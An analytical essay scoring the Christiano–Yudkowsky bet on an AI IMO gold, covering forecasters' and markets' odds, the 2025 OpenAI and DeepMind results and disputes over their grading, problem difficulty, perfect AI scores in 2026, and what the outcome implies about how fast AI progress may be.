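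Manifold's traders were more optimistic from the start, and their market was closer to the wager, though its terms were somewhat easier to meet. In February 2022 a reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* found the price at 58% and bet it down to 40%. He thought this was a very good bet but expected his play money to be locked up for years. Early prices in long-running markets are less trustworthy for this reason, since traders who know a price is wrong can often do better elsewhere. Early in 2023 a LessWrong user bet $500 of real money at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026, against Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded.

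The Manifold price was 69% after DeepMind's silver and 82% at some point in the first half of 2025. By 12 July, three days before the first exam paper, it had fallen to 45%.

The price on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* dropped from 82% to slightly below even odds, although no AI had failed at anything new. Traders had given reasons for doubt before the drop. AlphaProof couldn't do combinatorics, it had taken days rather than hours, and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, was poor at Olympiad problems. Hubert and colleagues, in a passage evidently written before that July, also describe the IMO as out of reach for language models and cite studies of how badly they wrote proofs. But traders knew most of this when the price was high. Christiano's detailed conditions, which appeared in the meantime, probably explain part of the drop, because they confirmed the time limit and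 made it less likely that a late attempt on an old paper would count.

### Superforecasters and experts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, began collecting forecasts of AI progress on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of school competition problems with short final answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the results up to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and the actual MATH scores fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

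The best evidence of what other forecasters expected from AI at the Olympiad comes from a tournament held between June and October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual IMO outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts had given it 8.6%.

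Both groups underestimated AI on all four benchmarks, the superforecasters more than the experts, and the Olympiad was the worst miss. The experts gave the result on MATH a 21.4% chance and the superforecasters 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 43.5% and 20.1% on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the other group were almost equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. That rule works well when most of the dramatic events on a list don't happen, but forecasters who habitually expect little change make large errors when one does. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and a forecaster's estimates of long-term risk,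 including the risk from AI. So being right about the Olympiad gives little indication of how far to trust a forecaster's predictions about human extinction.

### Were 8% and 16% unusual?

The penalty in the table is the log score, in bits, that each forecast earned when an AI won gold. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold by 2025 | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
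| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Subject experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 2.6 |
| Reader of Christiano's post | February 2022 | 30% | 1.7 |
| Manifold, after the reader's bet | February 2022 | 40% | 1.3 |

Christiano's 8% was almost the same as the tournament experts' figure and matched the 8% that Metaculus gave to the full Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky's 16% was about twice the experts' figure and seven times that of the superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. By the wager's rule, a gold was 2.8 bits of evidence for Yudkowsky over the superforecasters and 1.8 bits for Christiano over the same group. Christiano lost to Yudkowsky but beat the superforecasters by a wider margin, although they had months more evidence than he did.

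Yudkowsky's estimate was still modest among people who followed AI closely. Manifold's traders gave much higher odds, and Christiano had guessed that most people in deep learning would too. The forecasts of the tournament's subject experts don't support that guess, but "subject expert" is a broader category than people who train neural networks.

Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 aren't comparable to Christiano's and Yudkowsky's, which neither man changed after February 2022. By the time of DeepMind's silver-medal result, anyone still offering odds of 8% or 16% would have been ignoring most of the evidence.

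## What happened at the 2025 Olympiad, and were the terms met?

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each met Christiano's terms, and he confirmed it. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, and each scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The companies published the proofs, so anyone can check the mathematics. Outsiders have only the companies' own accounts of the running time, the hardware and any human help.

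### The systems

Contestants sat the two papers on 15 and 16 July on the Sunshine Coast in Australia. For the first time, the organisers also invited some AI companies to a side event, and these companies privately tested unreleased models on the new problems. A member of the Lean community's forum posted the IMO's closing statement about this in a thread started by Jiang (2025), *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*.

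OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. It used an experimental reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. Alexander Wei, who led the work, wrote that the model read the official problem statements and wrote natural-language proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Wei also said in the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reprinted on his blog, that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months.

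Wei credited general-purpose improvements in reinforcement learning and much longer thinking time, rather than methods designed for the Olympiad. It's easy to train a model on problems with a short final answer because a program can check the answer, but a proof can run to pages and takes an expert to mark. OpenAI said it had found techniques that work for tasks like this, but didn't describe them.

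"General-purpose" describes the methods better than the training material. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a three-person team set out a few months before the contest to use Olympiad problems to train a model to think for hours. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalled that when his colleague Noam Brown asked him, in his first week at OpenAI, when a model would win IMO gold, he thought 2025 was really unlikely.

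Google DeepMind followed on 21 July with an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the language model explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that the system worked from the official wording of the problems and finished within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit. A year earlier, DeepMind had needed experts to translate the problems and up to three days of computing.

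DeepMind had trained this version further, with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other problems that take many steps. It also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included general hints about how to approach IMO problems in the model's instructions. IMO coordinators, who mark the contestants' work, assessed the proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35 and said that the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

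Two other companies did well with formal proofs. Harmonic, an American start-up, announced on 28 July that its system, Aristotle, had solved the same five problems in Lean. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gave its Seed-Prover three days, far over the wager's time limit. The system solved four problems completely in that time and finished a fifth afterwards. Neither result affected the outcome, since Christiano needed only one success from any company.

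### Christiano's conditions

Christiano had published his conditions before the contest. The table sets them against what the two main companies reported.

| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Credible public announcement | 19 July | 21 July |
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Five, with a threshold of 35 | Five, with a threshold of 35 |
| At most four and a half hours for each day's problems | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
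| One proof for each problem, chosen by the system | One published proof each; method of choosing not described | One published proof each; the system combines its attempts |
| Ready before 15 July, with no changes afterwards | No sign of later changes | No sign of later changes |
| Defensible marking | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |

Some of the rules that Christiano had worried about did not matter. Both systems read the problems in ordinary language, so nobody had to judge a translation into Lean. The ban on partial credit made no difference because both systems earned their 35 points from five complete solutions.

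The condition that the system must be ready beforehand is the hardest to check. OpenAI published its proofs three days after the second paper. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, implied that his company could have announced its result on Friday 18 July, two days after that paper. Both companies announced within the week for which Christiano had promised the benefit of the doubt, and no evidence emerged that either had adjusted its system after failing. He would have treated a longer delay as suspicious, but his rule depended on when the attempt was made, and the IMO had asked companies to hold back their results until 28 July, so a late announcement would have been weak evidence of a late attempt.

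### Who marked the proofs

OpenAI chose its own markers. For each problem, three former IMO medallists marked the proof independently, and the company finalized the score only once all three agreed. Joseph Myers, who attended the contest, didn't think any of its 91 coordinators had been involved. In June, he and Buzzard had both said that coordinators, not developers, should mark an AI's natural-language proofs, so OpenAI's marking didn't meet their standard.

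The model's writing style made the marking more contentious. Its proofs are terse, and many sentences are missing words. One member of the Lean forum found them unreadable and worried that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Jiang, who had only skimmed them, thought they were quite clear mathematically, like someone explaining a proof aloud.

A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a former reserve for an IMO team, read both companies' published answers to problems 1, 4 and 5. He thought all of them would most likely get 7 points, although OpenAI's proof for problem 4 spent a long time making no progress. On problem 1, OpenAI's model took the approach he would expect from most people, while DeepMind's found a neater, less obvious one. This made him slightly suspicious that DeepMind's training data had included an equivalent problem, and extra impressed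 if it hadn't.

OpenAI scored exactly 35, so it would have missed gold if it had lost a single point on any of the five proofs. If each proof independently had a 95% chance of full marks, the chance of all five getting them would be 77%. Christiano could have conceded only part of the bet if the marking had been in real doubt, but he had agreed to accept a company's own marking if it was defensible. OpenAI's marking seems to meet that test, since the five published proofs have no known mathematical error and the qualified markers' scores were unanimous.

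DeepMind had better markers, but some IMO markers objected to how it described the grading. DeepMind called its results "officially graded and certified". A volunteer who had helped set and mark the problems replied in *IMO 2025* (2025) that any claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual graders is very different from marking through channels that all the officials endorse. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that coordinators normally consult one another to keep the marks consistent, whereas representatives of AI companies walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot.

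Neither objector names the company with the laptops. The coordinator also pointed out that no formal agreement governed how AI companies took part, and that a student's score is published even if it is zero, while a company can choose not to disclose a failure.

These criticisms of the word "official" are fair, but they are much weaker when applied to the score. The IMO's president publicly confirmed all 35 points, and nobody reported a gap in the proofs. Luong and Lockhart themselves add that the IMO reviewed the answers and did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model.

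### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, an IMO gold medalist, was the most prominent person to urge caution. He wrote that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance it gets, and with how people report the results, though people are tempted to treat AI's capability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within reach or not.

Tao imagined giving six students extra time and letting them use calculators, textbooks, proof assistants and the internet. They might also work on the same problem together and tell one another about dead ends, while their leader steered them towards promising approaches and submitted only the best of their six scripts. He was wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, without a controlled test that the competing companies had not designed themselves. He would not comment on any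 result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance, and said he did not have a particular result in mind.

OpenAI ruled out several of these changes in its announcement, including extra time, rewritten problems, tools and the internet. DeepMind ruled out extra time and rewritten problems. The remaining objection is mostly to the use of many parallel attempts. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* raised it about the common "best-of-n" method, in which a model writes several solutions and picks the strongest. Deep Think's parallel thinking is closer to Tao's example of students who also share their partial progress.

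Tao's argument is strong against the claim that these systems matched a student with a gold medal under equal conditions. It is weaker against the wager, which did not require equal conditions. Christiano had allowed any amount of hardware, any number of drafts, and any automatic rule for choosing among them. A company could therefore do what the team of six in Tao's argument did, as long as the choice was automatic.

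Christiano forbade a company from making separate full attempts and reporting the one that succeeded, but neither company said how many times it had run its system. OpenAI's result on problem 6 is slight evidence that people did not carefully select its answers, because Wei said the model "knew" it did not have a correct solution, but he declined to go into much detail about the setup. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate how much computing the companies had used, whether any human had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

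In June, Buzzard had worried that nobody would know which companies had tried and then kept quiet about a poor result. That uncertainty makes it harder to say how reliable AI systems were in July 2025, but a hidden failure at a third company would not invalidate the two successes.

### The solutions and the hints

DeepMind's collection of solutions and its hints look like the sort of help Tao had in mind. Contestants may not take notes or model solutions into the exam, but they spend years studying past problems and remember what they learn. A computer can store the same material in its training or in a document that it reads before each problem, and the rules that the wager borrowed from the IMO Grand Challenge prohibited only internet access. In a second forum thread, Jiang (2025), *openai claiming gold medal results*, a member quoted Brown as saying that OpenAI had also collected, curated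 and trained on high-quality mathematical data.

The hints matter to the wager mainly if someone wrote them after seeing the problems. Advice that applies to every Olympiad problem reveals nothing about the 2025 problems. But after the contest, some people got the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve several of the problems with additions such as a suggestion to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. A hint from someone who knows which method works can save a model most of the search. Christiano's rule against adjusting a system after seeing the problems would exclude those solutions.

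Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind published its prompts along with the proofs, so readers have to take the word "general" in DeepMind's description on trust. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* said he would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6 anywhere, since that number appears in the answer.

Christiano could have won only if both results were invalid, which is less likely because the doubts about each are different. OpenAI reported using no hints but arranged its own marking, while DeepMind supplied hints but had IMO coordinators mark the proofs. If each result had a one in five chance of breaking the terms, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both did would be 4%. Doubts that apply to both results, about hidden repeated attempts and late adjustments, would raise that figure somewhat.

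The public argument was mostly about whether OpenAI had been rude to publish so soon. It published within an hour of the students receiving their medals, while the companies that had cooperated with the IMO were still waiting, as the IMO had asked. Myers said the coordinators generally felt this was rude. Brown replied that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did.

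### The settlement

After OpenAI's announcement, the Manifold market on the wager jumped to 93%. One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought the result didn't yet count under the bet's terms but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording, which was that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. A later commenter there wrote, "The market has now resolved to yes, with Paul confirming."

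The confirmation came from Christiano, who lost credit by it. He had committed to detailed conditions while the market was still uncertain, so it would be hard to accuse him of bending them afterwards in either direction.

Two systems were ready in July, which satisfied both readings of "by 2025", unless the gold depended so much on an unusually easy exam that it didn't show the general ability Yudkowsky had described. Under Christiano's rule for scoring the wager, Yudkowsky earned his one bit of epistemic credit.

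### The hardest problem

Christiano's other forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, turned out well. Under his rule, the hardest problem of 2025 was problem 6, because it was a combinatorics problem and so neither exception applied.

vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, quotes the problem. Matilda has a grid of 2025 × 2025 unit squares and places rectangular tiles on it, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

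The best arrangement for the full grid takes 2,112 tiles, while the obvious one, which leaves the diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048. In a 4 × 4 grid, leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles, three on each side. Five are enough if a 2 × 2 tile goes in the middle and four 1 × 2 tiles go around it like a pinwheel, because the four squares left over fall in different rows and different columns. A solver has to find the better pattern for the full grid and then prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. vEnhance, a coordinator at the contest, wrote at the end of July that as far as he knew even finding the arrangement was beyond existing models.

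OpenAI's model submitted no solution to the hardest problem of 2025, and DeepMind's didn't solve it either, just as its earlier systems had failed on the hardest problem of 2024. Christiano's 4% forecast was therefore good, but it earned him no credit against Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability. If Yudkowsky had said 12%, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit on him under logarithmic scoring.

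In 2021 Christiano had also proposed a side bet on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put the chance at 20% and expected Yudkowsky to put it at 50%. If Yudkowsky had accepted the bet at 50%, the five solved problems would have given Christiano a factor of 1.6, or about two thirds of a bit, and won back most of what he lost on the gold. This suggests that he was better at judging which problems machines would fail to solve than how soon they would solve the rest. Yudkowsky never agreed to the 50%, though, so the gain is hypothetical and rests on Christiano's guess about his opponent.

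### Markets that went the other way

Bets on what sounded like the same event did not all resolve the same way. In the market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, 929 traders bought and sold about $1 million worth of shares. Under its rules, the market resolves to YES if any AI gets a gold medal at the IMO by the end of 2025, but the deciding sources are the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. In the last trades, a share that would pay a dollar if the answer was NO cost 99.9 cents. The July results had not persuaded these traders that either source would declare a winner.

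The Grand Challenge required Lean proofs and open-source software. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize is a $10 million competition to encourage open-source models. OpenAI and DeepMind wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept their systems private, so neither could win on those terms. The Grand Challenge also had no active organisers to announce a winner. Buzzard had anticipated this problem in June, when he worried on the Lean forum that people might have "lots of money riding on my opinion" about whether an AI had met the challenge.

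The Metaculus question about publicly available language models also had stricter terms than the wager, and the July systems did not meet them. Models that anyone could use were much weaker. In June, Jiang predicted that the best of them would score between 8 and 21 points, and after the contest he wrote that they had scored near the low end of his predictions. vEnhance noted that problem 3 was the only one that any public model solved consistently in tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competition problems.

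Such differences in the rules may partly explain why prediction markets disagreed before the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that markets with slightly stricter criteria had put the chance of an AI gold in 2025 below 20%, while the Manifold market on the wager was near even odds.

The real-money market also shows that the outcome depended on Christiano and Yudkowsky dropping the open-source rule. If they had kept it, the private systems of July 2025 would not have counted, and Christiano would have won his eighth of a bit.

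## Was the 2025 gold the luck of an easy paper?

The 2025 gold was partly luck. Five of the six problems that year were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, and systems of the same ability would probably have missed gold in most recent years. But a year later AI systems solved all six problems on a paper that students found harder. A less favorable paper in 2025 would probably have delayed the first AI gold by only a year, though that would have been enough for Christiano to win the wager.

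Christiano had expected luck to matter. He worried that an ordinary theorem prover might be given a paper on which four solutions were enough for gold, as in 2015. In 2025 the threshold was 35, the highest since 2005 according to the IMO's *Results* page, so a machine needed five complete solutions. The luck was instead that five of the problems were within its reach.

### The six problems

Evan Chen, the coordinator who blogs as vEnhance, rates Olympiad problems on a scale that in practice runs from 0 to 50 in steps of 5. His *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) defines 5 as very easy for the IMO, 25 as medium, 40 as hard and 50 as "brutal", meaning solved by about five contestants or fewer. He warns that the ratings are only his opinion, and they describe difficulty for well-trained students, not computers. He rated the 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50.

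In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Greg Burnham used these ratings to judge the AI results. An IMO paper usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. The 2025 paper had five problems rated 25 or lower and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other paper had at least five problems rated 25 or lower (the 2001 paper, where all six were), and only two other problems were rated 50. Burnham concluded that the AI systems had been given five problems no harder than ones AI could already solve, and one much harder than anything it had solved. The results therefore placed their ability somewhere in the very wide range between medium and brutal.

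Problem 3 was meant to be one of the two hardest. Chen, who helped mark it, woke at five one morning to try it and had written out a full solution by six. He normally considers himself lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours. He knew then that the jury had misjudged its difficulty and that the medal thresholds would be high.

The students' results support his view. Chen wrote that those ranked 9th to 90th had all essentially solved five problems. According to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on problem 6 and only six solved it, so the five were nearly always problems 1 to 5. At least 80 students, about one in eight, must have solved problem 3 or come very close. In 2017, contestants averaged only 0.042 points out of 7 on problem 3, partly because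 they had spent their time on problem 2.

Problem 3 of 2025 concerns functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than cn. The condition holds for every a and b, so a solver can learn a lot by substituting values. Setting both a and b to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Substituting prime numbers then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or every value of f is a power of 2. A little more work gives f(n) ≤ 4n, and an example shows that no constant smaller than 4 works. Burnham thought anyone could solve the problem by doing the obvious thing, which language models had been good at for some time.

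Problem 1 was the easiest for students but harder for machines. It asks how many of n lines can slant in certain directions if together they cover a triangular array of points. A student can see that when n is at least 4, one line must lie along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, so only the case n = 3 needs checking. Chen's solution makes this step in one sentence, while the models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind needed paragraphs of algebra. According to Burnham, the models lacked spatial intuition and made up for it with extra thinking time.

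### What public models could do

Two months before the contest, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 US Olympiad. Burnham argued that Deep Think therefore needed no new abilities to solve the IMO problems rated 25 or lower.

Weaker public models had also done fairly well on the 2025 paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of those MathArena tested, solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5, where the gaps in its proofs were fairly small. For each attempt, MathArena had the model write 32 solutions and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament, which used ten to a hundred times more computing than a single answer. No public model solved problem 1.

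The private systems solved five problems without a logical gap, though they could submit only one proof for each. Burnham considered this a real advance in reliability. The result suggested that models could learn to meet a strict standard that nobody had turned into a program. He still thought it gave little evidence about whether the models had gained new abilities.

That distinction helps in judging AI's mathematical talent, but it matters less for the wager. Five nearly correct proofs would not have won gold under Christiano's terms, so the public models lacked the reliability they needed.

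### Burnham's forecast

Burnham had warned before the contest that medals are "a fickle metric", because the threshold depends on how students score and machines find different problems hard. In that earlier essay for Epoch AI (2025), he gave four probabilities:

- 70% that AlphaProof, DeepMind's formal prover, would win gold, almost always by grinding through problems that needed little creativity
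- 5% that AlphaProof would impress people with its creativity
- 60% that at least one language model would solve three problems, which he expected to earn bronze or silver
- 5% that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6

He meant a kind of creativity missing from AlphaProof's proof of problem 6 in 2024. A person would prove general facts about the problem's function and build on them, starting with the fact that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly, producing a long case-by-case argument that no mathematician would want to read.

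Burnham's first two forecasts assumed that AlphaProof's results would come out, but Google DeepMind announced a result from a language model instead, so those forecasts were never tested. The event he had put at 60% happened. So did the last one, which he had put at 5%, because language models solved problem 3. That forecast loses 4.3 bits on the log score, more than Christiano lost on his 8%, and Burnham had made it only weeks before the contest.

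Burnham had also written that a language model solving problem 3 or 6 would show, at a minimum, a leap forward in writing proofs. After the contest he called the progress incremental. He had judged a problem's difficulty by its position on the paper, which was misleading in 2025. His revision is reasonable, since Chen had found problem 3 too easy before the students sat the exam. But the ease of that problem doesn't fully explain why Burnham's forecast was too low. He had thought language models might solve four problems if both medium ones suited them, or only two if neither did. They solved five, with full marks on each.

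### One level of skill, eleven papers

The effect of the paper is easier to see with three imaginary systems whose skill never changes. The first perfectly solves every problem that Chen rates 25 or lower, and nothing harder. The other two have limits of 30 and 35. The table shows how many points each would have scored on every paper from 2015 to 2025.

| Year | Gold threshold | Solves up to 25 | Solves up to 30 | Solves up to 35 |
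|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 26 | 21 | 35 (gold) | 42 (gold) |
| 2016 | 29 | 28 | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| 2017 | 25 | 14 | 14 | 21 |
| 2018 | 31 | 21 | 28 | 28 |
| 2019 | 31 | 28 | 28 | 35 (gold) |
| 2020 | 31 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2021 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 28 (gold) |
| 2022 | 34 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2023 | 32 | 21 | 28 | 35 (gold) |
| 2024 | 29 | 21 | 21 | 28 |
| 2025 | 35 | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |

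The weakest system would have won gold only in 2025, when the threshold was at its highest. A system that could solve every problem rated up to 30 would have won gold in three of the eleven years. Raising that limit to 35 would have been enough in six years, and raising it to 40 would have been enough in all eleven.

The systems that won gold in 2025 probably belong near the middle column. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30. The public version, which was weaker than the one that won gold, failed all six times when Burnham gave it a problem rated 35 that AlphaProof had also missed. With a limit of 30, a system would have scored 21 on the 2024 paper, eight points short of gold, and would also have missed gold in 2022 and 2023. If this is roughly right, the 2025 paper was the only one of the four covered by the wager on which those systems could have won gold.

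Real systems don't have such neat limits. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved a problem rated 40 and missed one rated 35. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and missed the one rated 5. The table therefore gives a fair picture of how much papers vary, but only a rough estimate of what any particular system would have scored.

It does weaken the case that Yudkowsky won on his own wording. He had suggested testing the AI on unseen problems from past papers, and a system with a limit of 30 would have missed gold on eight of these eleven papers. But Christiano's terms required gold in only one year, and he had already allowed for a lucky paper when he chose 8%, so the luck doesn't excuse his forecast.

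### The case for a real advance

The gold threshold rises when a paper is easy, which removes some of the luck. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of writing a perfect proof for each of five easier problems and no chance on the sixth. With a threshold of 35, it must solve all five and wins gold 33% of the time. With a threshold of 28, it can fail on one and wins 74% of the time. The students' high scores in 2025 raised the threshold to 35 and so more than halved this system's chances. An easy paper therefore helps most when a system is very reliable.

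The higher gold threshold only partly corrects for an easy paper, because it depends on students' scores. If a paper is easy for students and even easier for machines, the threshold will not rise enough to cancel the machines' advantage. In 2025, the two AI systems scored 35, as did 45 of the 72 gold medallists, and the other 27 scored higher.

The 2025 result was also informative, even on an easy paper, because of the kind of system that won. Burnham had said beforehand that gold for AlphaProof might reveal nothing, but that gold or silver for a language model would show that such models were getting better at proofs. Christiano had imagined a specialised prover getting lucky, whereas the 2025 winners were language models that wrote full proofs in the time allowed.

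### The 2026 Olympiad

The next IMO was held in Shanghai, with papers on 15 and 16 July 2026. The gold cutoff was 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), six fewer than in 2025. The British team finished equal eighth of 117 countries, but five of its six members scored at most one point on each of problems 3 and 6. One of those five won gold with 29 points, from four complete solutions and one point on problem 6.

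Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores of 42. RedNote, which runs the social network Xiaohongshu, used dots-note-3.0, a test version of the lightest model in its range, as Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei used a system called Celia. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026) reported that only seven of the 666 students also scored 42. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and they had a time limit for submitting solutions. According to RedNote, the rules banned human intervention, and the IMO's organisers marked the solutions.

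Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, also gave the paper to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for all four. His test is weaker evidence, since he ran it himself and Evan Chen had posted full solutions online by 17 July, but it suggests that the two official scores were not flukes.

A perfect score meets Christiano's hardest-problem rule whichever problem the rule selects. Problem 6 in the IMO's published list (2026) is number theory, so neither exception applies and it counts. It concerns a sequence that starts with any whole number above 1. Each later term is the next larger number that shares a factor greater than 1 with every term so far. The task is to prove that the gaps between terms eventually repeat, and in fact do so from the start.

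Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) give an example that starts at 15 and continues 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45. From 15 onwards, the sequence contains exactly the multiples of 6, 10 and 15, so the pattern repeats every 30. The general proof must show that only finitely many primes matter. If a term has a very large prime factor, the solver can replace that prime with copies of a small one and get an earlier term that already imposes the same conditions. Whether a number belongs to the sequence then depends only on its remainder after division by the product of the small primes, so the pattern repeats.

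The 2025 paper can explain why the first gold came that year, but not why AI reached the gold-medal standard. The best systems probably needed a favourable paper in 2025, but a year later they solved every problem on an unfavourable one. Christiano had given a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, and it happened in 2026. In July 2025, Alexander Wang, a student with three IMO gold medals, had told an interviewer that the chance of a perfect AI score the next year was 50-50.

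### After the Olympiad

Most of the doubts in July 2025 were about what gold would lead to. In remarks that Willison (2025) reprinted on 21 July, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the result "obviously immensely impressive". He then asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not". The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a particular function equals zero, which controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

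Litt pointed out that IMO contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed the likely obstacles as long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He allowed that some of these might be overcome soon, or might already have been, but he advised people not to read too much into recent progress. In the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, another expert made the bolder prediction that AI was less than a year from helping to solve open research problems.

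The bolder forecast held up. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. Scientific American described a test in which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to mark AI answers to research questions. They accepted a proof if a journal would have asked only for minor revisions. The models were especially good at finding obscure references and at working at length through familiar kinds of mathematics. Burnham had seen similar strengths in the solutions to the easier Olympiad problems.

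In November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's remark, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Litt was right that an Olympiad medal gave no clear sign that such a proof was coming. The five problems AI solved in Australia were much too easy to show whether the obstacles on his list would last another year or a decade.

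## Does the outcome favour abrupt or gradual progress?

The gold came sooner than either man thought likely, but it is weak evidence about whether AI progress is abrupt or gradual. The argument about takeoff was over how quickly AI gets from one level of ability to the next, and the wager tested only whether AI would achieve one thing by a deadline.

### What Christiano said a gold would mean

Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He said a gold might also raise his probability of an abrupt, or "hard", takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He thought he could predict the next few years well enough that a gold should surprise him. If one came anyway, he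 reasoned, his error bars were too narrow and Yudkowsky had a point about how hard the future is to predict.

These shifts are large, since going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds and going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by 2.3. Christiano treated a gold as at least as much evidence about the future of AI as about the two men's forecasting.

Christiano's figures also imply two forecasts that he never stated. He gave a gold an 8% chance, and after a gold he would have given an abrupt takeoff even odds, so a gold with an abrupt takeoff had a 4% chance, as did a gold with a gradual one. He gave an abrupt takeoff 30% overall. The chance of a gold was therefore 4 in 30, or 13%, if an abrupt takeoff was coming, and 4 in 70, or 6%, if a gradual one was. Somebody who shared all of Christiano's other opinions but felt sure of an abrupt takeoff should have given a gold a 13% chance, not far below Yudkowsky's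 16%.

Christiano connected a school contest with takeoff because he thought a gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on "sociological facts and engineering effort" than on machine learning systems growing steadily. The idea seems to be that if programs went from solving the occasional easy problem to winning gold within four years, the ability must have been within reach for some time before a company decided to build it. Other abilities might also be within reach, and AI could then gain them as fast as companies chose to work on them.

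Christiano also listed what a gold would not test, which included most of what he and Yudkowsky had argued about that autumn. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a gold couldn't show whether trends are reliable. Few people worked on it, so a gold had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. It wasn't worth much money, so a gold couldn't show whether investors would invest heavily in valuable uses of AI before AI became very powerful. He didn't expect to learn much about the nature of intelligence, because he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

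He would have moved 20 percentage points on takeoff because of an event that he called "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition". This is a little odd but consistent, since a jump in a neglected field doesn't refute a rule about crowded ones but does suggest that neglected fields hold more untapped potential than he had thought. Still, a reader who takes his list of exclusions seriously has reason to move less than he said he would.

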